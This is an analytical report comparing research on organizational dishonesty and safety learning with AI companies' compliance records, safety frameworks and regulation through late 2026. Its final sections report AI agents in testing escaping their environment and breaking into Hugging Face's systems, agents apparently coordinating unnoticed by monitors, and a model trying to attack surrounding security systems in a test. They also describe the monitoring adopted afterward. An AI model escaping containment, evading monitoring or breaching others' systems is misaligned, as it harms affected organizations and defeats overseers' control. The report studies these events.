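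Under-reporting does not cast doubt on the mining result. If dangerous mines had hidden most of their injuries, the mines with few reports would have had more deaths, but the researchers found that they had fewer. Hidden injuries would have weakened the link they measured, so the real one may be stronger. Many of the complaints against financial advisers come from customers, who have no reason to protect the firm. But customers who don't understand their investments complain less, so a firm that prefers such customers will look better than it is.

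### Do small breaches lead to larger ones?

None of these records can test the erosion view properly, because no regulator chooses at random which firms to leave unpunished. Psychologists can run experiments with a similar random assignment, using students and small sums of money.

The experiments cited most often as evidence of erosion are in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students solved mathematics problems in three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers work out later who had cheated. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. A second group earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For the third group, the payment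 rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50, and these students cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

The researchers argue that people find a small cheat easy to excuse and can then use the same excuse for a larger one. With 73 students in three groups, a few determined cheaters could account for much of a doubling, but the team reported the same general pattern across its four experiments.

In 2016 a team led from University College London used brain scans to study how dishonesty grows with repetition. The researchers showed 55 people pictures of jars of pennies and asked them to advise a partner on how much money each jar held. In some rounds people earned more if the partner guessed too high. Over 60 rounds they exaggerated more and more when it earned them money, but not when it cost them money. In a follow-up with 25 others, exaggeration that helped only the partner didn't grow either.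 The team scanned 25 of the original 55 and found that activity in a region centred on the amygdala, which responds to emotional events, fell as the lies went on. The more it fell, the more the next lie tended to grow. People may have been getting used to a discomfort that had held them back.

Later experiments have only partly reproduced this. The London team had paid people for one round chosen at random, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, thought this might matter. They asked 76 students to roll a die on a screen 20 times and write down each result, with more money for higher numbers, while the computer secretly recorded the true rolls. Lying rose steadily when students were paid for one random round, but rose and then fell when they were paid for every round. In a further experiment with 130 students, all paid for every round, lying kept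 rising among those whom the researchers had made dissatisfied with their pay. The researchers interpret this to mean that people stop cheating when they feel they have earned enough.

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had already tested the payment idea and found no support for it. In their first experiment, 40 people reported 90 private die rolls, all of which counted towards their pay. Honest reports would average 3.5. The average was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so lying fell slightly, if at all. In the next experiment, 46 people worked under both payment schemes, and lying didn't rise significantly under either. These participants were also memorizing strings of letters, which made them lie less and may have hidden a slow rise. Still, escalation that depends on such details is weak evidence for a general law about organizations.

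*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, by Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, gives direct evidence against gradual descent. In its four studies, people were more likely to pay a large bribe when it was their first opportunity than when they had already had the chance to pay a small one. In the game, described in Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, the player runs a construction company that bids against a rival for a $120,000 contract. The large bribe is a trip to Paris for the official, who then settles every tied bid in the player's favour. Some players can first invite the official to a banquet, which wins half of the ties. In the first study, with 86 students, the odds of paying the large bribe were almost five times higher when players did not have the banquet option first, according to Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*.

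Two of the researchers suggest that people can excuse a single large offence as an exception, while a series of offences forces them to admit what they are doing. That sounds plausible, but so does Welsh's opposite explanation about small excuses. Welsh's students took more and more money for the same lie, while the bribery game offered two separate acts. NASA's handling of the rings, where each flight's damage set the standard for the next, looks more like Welsh's game, and Volkswagen's decision to cheat with software looks more like the bribery game.

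Research on dishonesty has had trouble replicating some of its findings. Verschuere et al. (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, coordinated many laboratories to test whether reminding people of moral rules reduces cheating, and found no effect. Small samples and surprising results are common in this research, and the escalation experiments have both.

All of these experiments also leave out toleration, since the students thought nobody knew what they had done. A company whose inspector notices a missed deadline and does nothing learns that the rule doesn't count. It might learn this much faster than private guilt fades. A useful experiment would catch people in small breaches, punish a random half of them, and then raise the possible harm.

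### Larger sums

One line of research does vary the stakes. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experiments with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. In the typical design, people roll a die or toss a coin in private and report the result, and a higher report earns more. Nobody can catch an individual, but the researchers know what honest reports would average, so they can estimate how much the group lied. People took only about a quarter of the extra money available from lying. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to about $50, and its size made almost no difference to how much people lied.

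If people lie at a similar rate for a dollar and for fifty, their conduct over small sums is some guide to their conduct over larger ones, which mildly supports using early records as a predictor. Similarly, Reis and colleagues found that people lied no more to avoid losing money than to gain it.

The result is hard to apply to industry, however. Fifty dollars is far less than the profits on a new engine or the cost of a shuttle delay. The experiments also raise the stakes by increasing the liar's reward. When a technology becomes dangerous, the harm to other people grows too, and with it the chance of disgrace, prosecution or the closure of a whole industry. A company might be no more tempted by a larger prize and still become much more careful once a mistake could kill people.

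One of the experiments by Welsh's team comes a little closer to that situation. The researchers asked people to think about risk and bad outcomes minutes before they had the chance to cheat, and their cheating did not get worse over time. This is the nearest thing in the laboratory to a reset, but it tested a single reminder, and companies have to keep the risks in mind for years.

### How long organizations remember

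Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied drug companies to find out why organizations that learn from serious errors later make more of them. They argue that a serious error draws a company's attention to safety and the company learns, but that over time its attention returns to efficiency and new products, the lessons fade, and the risk of another serious error rises. Their evidence fits this pattern.

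On this account a reset is real but temporary, which is roughly what happened at NASA between *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The same company can therefore look careful or careless depending on when someone examines it. Its record from the year after an accident will make it look more careful than it usually is, so a regulator should ask how long ago its last bad scare was. Some of the first improvement may be luck, because serious errors are rare and a firm will nearly always look better just after one than it did when the error happened. A pattern of rising risk many years later is harder to attribute to luck.

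Organizations could in principle stay attentive to safety without having accidents, by learning from near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested this on U.S. airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses, but only when the danger was obvious. They did not improve after events that had the same potential for disaster but no clear warning sign.

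That finding supports part of the reset view, since airlines changed after accidents that were not their own. It also weakens the hope that low-stakes lapses will serve as warnings. In earlier experiments, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew a venture had narrowly escaped failure chose riskier options than people who did not, because they counted the escape as a success. NASA's managers likewise counted shuttle flights that survived foam strikes as successes.

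## AI companies' compliance record up to mid-2026

Mines, restaurants and airlines have inspectors whose files researchers can study. AI companies had no such inspectors in their first years of writing safety rules. The evidence on whether they followed those rules comes mostly from what the companies chose to publish, and from outsiders who compared those publications with the companies' promises.

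### What the companies promised

Some companies promised in their safety frameworks to hold a model back until the protections it needed were ready. By early 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework (Williams and Freund, 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Governments collected promises too, and California then turned one kind of promise into a legal duty.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 |
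|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Seven companies at first, 15 by September 2023, and Apple from July 2024 | 16 companies from several countries | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, report publicly on abilities and limits | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own limits | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, make no misleading statements about compliance |
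| Penalty | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework requires, then requires the company to follow it. A large developer that breaks its own rule risks a fine, but one that changes the rule in any important way only has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to break a rule therefore has a reason to change it first, and every company has a reason to write vague rules.

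### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether outside experts test a company's models. Two of the researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

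OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13.3%. The published paper gives the average as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results, but the 16 scores it lists average about 52.5%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The results section also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.)

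A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence of protection, not that a company had none. Security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Some of the companies with zeros hardly developed models of their own, so they had little to protect from theft. The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen of the 16 companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although only eight made models that produce either.

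The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company with weaker models could ignore most of the commitments without violating them.

The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of safety, but the companies clearly differed in how seriously they took the same promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap. The disposition view predicts lasting differences between companies. But the early signatories included most of the leading developers, which had more tests to describe and more people asking about those tests.

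### Lapses and replies

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, without the safety report that companies usually publish with a new model. Google said that the release was experimental and that the report would come when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not change its dangers. Google published a six-page document on 16 April and a longer one in late April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

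xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was missing more documents. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published a draft framework that applied only to future models. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and published the revision in August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It published a report about six weeks after the release.

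Late reports alone hardly distinguish xAI from Google, whose full report was also about five weeks late. Fairly careful companies seem to break this rule too. xAI's record is worse mainly because it also missed its own deadline for a framework.

Anthropic reported its own lapses of 2024, which included finishing tests three days late. Anthropic (2026) lists another on its policy updates page. The policy called for tests that could show a model to be a safe distance below each danger threshold, measured as a sixfold increase in effective compute, but in one area the tests were not designed to do this. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were growing smoothly at the time, but said that precise predictions might become necessary later. This lapse matters more than the three-day delay because, without a known margin, a model can pass one round of tests and cross the threshold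 before the next. The company responded by acknowledging the problem in the new policy.

The first dispute under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first model the company was treating as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

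OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. According to Fortune, it argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

The Midas Project's claim is unproven, and only California's attorney general can seek a penalty. But OpenAI's concession is a problem for the law whether or not the claim is correct. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, a duty to follow its framework restrains it much less than the law's text suggests.

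### The dispute over insiders

The dispute in May 2025 was about the security of model weights, where the White House scores had been lowest. Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, requires the company to protect its weights well against most would-be thieves, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own employees. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

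Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute so that it can meet it. Outsiders did not know how many people the new exclusion covered, and he suspected it was a large share of the technical staff. Such an exclusion matters for outside attacks as well as dishonest employees, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt also thought the exclusion would make poor security harder to notice. Under the old rule, employees could ask themselves whether they would be able to steal the weights, and complain if so.

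Anthropic had justified the change by arguing that theft contributes little to the danger that amateurs will build weapons with a model's help, and that the danger from models that automate AI research does not depend on theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the first argument, though he thought stolen weights might spread widely. He rejected the second, because a less careful company or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

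Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking the old rule. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic reached that point before 14 May while its protections met only the looser standard, it was out of compliance until it changed the footnote. He offered innocent explanations too. Anthropic might have had stronger protections that were too burdensome to maintain, or it might have deleted any weights held outside secure storage. It might also have decided only after changing the rule that the model needed ASL-3. He hoped not, because that would have left just eight days between the decision and the release.

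Greenblatt wrote that a period of weaker security for Claude Opus 4 did not seem "like that big of a deal". But he thought possible noncompliance, especially if nobody reported it, should be worrying "even while the stakes are relatively low". Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it had kept its rules, and they would have to do the same when models were far more dangerous.

Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky gave an insider's account that partly supports the suspicion. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that staff had understood ASL-3 security in two ways. Some believed it required that even skilled employees with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it set a lower standard,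 which he thought Anthropic probably met comfortably. If the first group read the old text correctly, Anthropic was probably not going to comply and changed the rule instead. If the second group was right, the new footnote only cleared up a misunderstanding.

The amended wording led to another argument that November. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) pointed out that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, but an executive at one of those companies could order a team to copy the weights from the company's own machines. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 in full at its cloud providers. Karnofsky said the threat was out of scope because he counted people with that kind of access as insiders. Nobody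 Habryka had asked outside Anthropic understood "insider" that way.

When Habryka pressed him, Karnofsky said he had asked around and was still not sure why the definition was worded as it was, and he promised to argue for a clearer one. Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three cloud companies would attempt such a theft within a year, and compared such an attempt to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which had also looked like a foolish risk for a large company to take.

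An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could have settled most of each dispute. Instead, the public learned what the rule meant from comments on an internet forum, six months after the company began relying on it.

### Stricter protections without proof of danger

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is also the best evidence that an AI company will tighten its conduct before anything goes wrong. Anthropic said its policy required the stricter standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Like a British safety case, this rule put the burden of proof on whoever thought the model safe. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so it switched on the protections without evidence that the model was dangerous. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work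 on them while its newest model still did not need them.

The protections create work for Anthropic and inconvenience its customers. They include filters that screen what people ask a model and what it answers, and these sometimes block harmless requests. Karnofsky describes handling customers' complaints, deciding who could have an exemption, and getting the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without its policy. The company kept the protections although, nine months later and after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

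Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to have crossed the same line and had much weaker protections. If he was right, the company with the longest published list of lapses was also the most careful of the three on this point, a pattern also seen in safety reporting in other industries.

The episode is a limited test, however. When Anthropic (2026) announced the next version of its policy, it said it had been able to adopt these protections on its own and at reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of higher levels.

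### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic published that next version, version 3, on 24 February 2026. It drops the pledge in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company had called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop foreign governments from stealing weights, are now industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic will adopt if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

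None of this was noncompliance, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls a "living document", and earlier versions already contained an escape clause. A count of broken rules would therefore leave out the company's withdrawal of its most demanding promise in February 2026.

On 10 February, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and how it had reduced them. Version 3 replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the obligation. Anthropic had chosen to publish a report on much the same risks for Opus 4.6, so the immediate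 loss was small. Still, this was the second time in a year that it had relaxed a requirement when it was close to having to meet it.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had been pushing for it for about a year. He argues that the old policy was badly designed, and does not claim that today's risks are high or that the change responds to new danger. People understood the policy's higher levels to require defences against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. He thought a pause by one company would let less careful rivals take the lead. He also doubted that it would alarm governments, because a company could be unable to show that a model is safe and still be far from convincing others that it is dangerous.

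He also says the policy was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company's decisions were unreasonable.

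This part of his defence should most trouble anyone who trusts a reset planned in advance. The stricter rules start only when somebody reports that a threshold has been crossed, and the more burdensome those rules are, the stronger the reason not to report it. Version 3 eases this pressure by removing the burden, which should make it easier for staff to report honestly, but a report no longer forces the company to do much.

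The critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the policy later, but objected that people had relied on the promise. In an earlier online argument, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and had quoted the original policy's statement that "we commit to pause" when safety procedures fell behind. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had benefited from the impression that the policy was binding and must now expect people to believe its promises less.

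Hubinger answered that he had said where the lines were but had not promised that they would never move. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. But he thought people should judge each revision on its merits, because a company that fears any change will keep bad rules. Habryka agreed that dropping the policy was right but still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the new version at first but came to like it more because they thought honesty about limits was better than a promise nobody would keep. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the risk reports.

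Version 3 may well be the better policy, but the critics have the stronger case on whether a company's published rules predict its conduct. A reader in 2023 who took Anthropic's pledge to pause literally would have predicted wrongly. It would have been more accurate to assume that Anthropic would keep the rules that weren't too burdensome and change the others.

By Barkett and colleagues' test, most of version 3 counts as normalization, since the language became more permissive and Anthropic cited competition as a main reason. Later revisions are mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to ask for outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

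### Did the laggards stay behind?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has graded companies on safety four times. Its independent reviewers read a file of evidence on each company and grade it in six areas, and the overall grade is the average. The fourth edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
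|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition. If the fourth edition had ranked the six original companies at random, the same three would have had a 1 in 20 chance of finishing on top again.

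The first edition's split between the leaders and the rest held for the next 19 months, but its order below the leaders was a poor guide to later rankings. Meta was last in 2024 and is now fourth. xAI climbed to fourth and then fell to seventh, behind both Z.ai and Alibaba.

Changes in method explain some of the movement in grades. The number of indicators, the individual items that reviewers consider, went from 42 to 33, then to 35, and is now 37. The latest edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined a panel of seven. Reviewers also decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so the same evidence can lead to a different grade from one edition to the next.

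Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02, which a single reviewer's opinion could account for. xAI's fall is too large to explain this way. A D starts at 1.0, so its score dropped by at least 0.35. Both new indicators are in the same one of the six areas, and even if they had lowered xAI's score there by a full grade point, its average would have fallen by only about 0.17. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

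The stability at the top is harder to interpret because many of the reviewers served on more than one panel and knew the earlier results, and a company's reputation may influence its grades. The index also gives companies credit for publishing their rules, answering the survey and even endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence, which the institute itself supports. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, but they too relied on what companies publish. Neither ranking can show which company would best protect its model weights from a determined thief.

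The companies' standards have weakened even though their ranking has stayed stable. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four highest-graded companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers again ranked Anthropic first but urged it to reverse the change in version 3. The disposition view fits the order of the companies, but it does not explain why the leaders loosened the same promise. Erosion could explain that, and so could competitive pressure on all of them at once.

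They loosened it as the stakes rose. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. In June, days after the public release of a related model, Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the incidents of July.

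## What AI companies and governments did after the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that some of their models had also got into outside systems.

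The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). As at Three Mile Island, people were frightened by how much worse it might have been.

The months since then are a test of the three views. If the reset view is right, OpenAI and its rivals should have tightened their conduct at about the same time. Earlier habits will probably persist if either the disposition view or the erosion view is right.

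### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI changed a lot in six weeks. The dates below come from three of its posts, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | Stopped research runs in which its newest models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, then let them resume case by case |
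| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "Critical" hacking ability, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
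| Early September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

"Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework OpenAI first published in December 2023. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached this level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) adds that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to slow one of its own models over hacking risks.

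The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and widen its monitoring. Automated detectors now check every reinforcement learning run, and every test in which a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. If a detector finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

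OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it spends on running the models it monitors. The expense recurs every time one of those models runs, so it is better evidence of changed conduct than a promise in a published policy, which costs nothing to make.

The new monitoring also shows how limited OpenAI's earlier monitoring was. The company conceded that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. The accident happened in an area it was hardly monitoring. At a security conference on 5 August, its staff said that the agents had been working together for months before the attack, apparently without the company noticing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that checking agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

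### What set off the pause

When OpenAI announced the pause, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined their urgency. If so, the pause is a poor example of the usual reset view, in which an accident frightens a company into changing. OpenAI would instead have kept a promise it made in 2023, when its models were far from the threshold, which is the kind of planned reset Anthropic once promised. That would be somewhat surprising, since the Future of Life Institute had just listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally.

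But OpenAI's dates suggest that the accident mattered. The company stopped the risky research runs immediately after the attack, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. If the two-week pause was over by the time OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, three days before the company said Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training after the incident "in order to harden our training infrastructure".

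A company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to describe its new safeguards as repairs. OpenAI may also have meant only that it had been planning better monitoring for some time, which could be true. The accident and the alarming test result came within about three weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. That makes it harder to predict how other companies will behave. If test results alone are enough to make a company stop, the public can hope for caution before the next accident, but if it took an accident, companies that have not had one may carry on as before.

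The incident may also have prompted a smaller change at OpenAI. On 9 September the company's non-profit foundation, which controls the business, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company's governance, notes that a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general already required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and that the deadline was about six weeks away. The critics suspect the appointment was a public relations move. The incident could still have influenced the choice of Christiano, even if it did not create the vacancy.

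The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted the large run three weeks after its first warning about Astra and released the model within about a month of that warning. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger*. Software is quicker to repair than a rocket booster, and OpenAI had some evidence that its repairs worked. In a simulated test, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and judged the test itself while it had a model waiting for release.

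### Requests for stricter rules

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed before it passed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed the attack voluntarily. The state also took the view that the rules did not apply, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

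OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defines these narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Incidents that damaged only the developer's own systems would apparently not count, although OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August that its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout development, which might partly address such cases.

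OpenAI's request for a stricter law was quite different from the American oil industry's behaviour after Piper Alpha, when its main lobby opposed making safety management compulsory. A commercial motive could explain the request, since OpenAI had already paid for monitoring that its rivals might lack. The request would still be consistent with the reset view, which doesn't require anyone to have pure motives.

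Pressure also came from inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In August Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the idea, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

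That agreement soon led to a lawsuit. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' claim that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Whatever its merits, the suit shows how hard it is for an industry to tighten its conduct together without the government's help. Most of the utilities that founded INPO, by contrast, did not compete with one another.

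### The White House accord and the states

The American government has responded mainly with voluntary agreements. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

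The companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone has set the standards for the audits, which is an odd order. The accord also resembles the White House commitments of 2023, which companies seem to have kept unevenly. The auditors are the promising part, because outsiders could not settle the disputes over Anthropic's security rules without access to its systems. The new auditors' access will depend on their contracts. Neither deadline had passed by early December.

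The states have been more willing to use the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a group of 15 states that want OpenAI to account for the July breach. California opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued in November.

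In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, Scott Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, then uses its powers to check what they say about them. They think California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. What happened in July supports this view, since the law's first important test was an event that it did not require anyone to report.

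### The missing risk tiers

The best evidence that conduct has persisted concerns a promise OpenAI made in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, two months before the incident. OpenAI published the framework to show how it met SB 53, which makes such promises binding. It promised to assess each new model for four risks and place it in one of three tiers for each. The risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a system.

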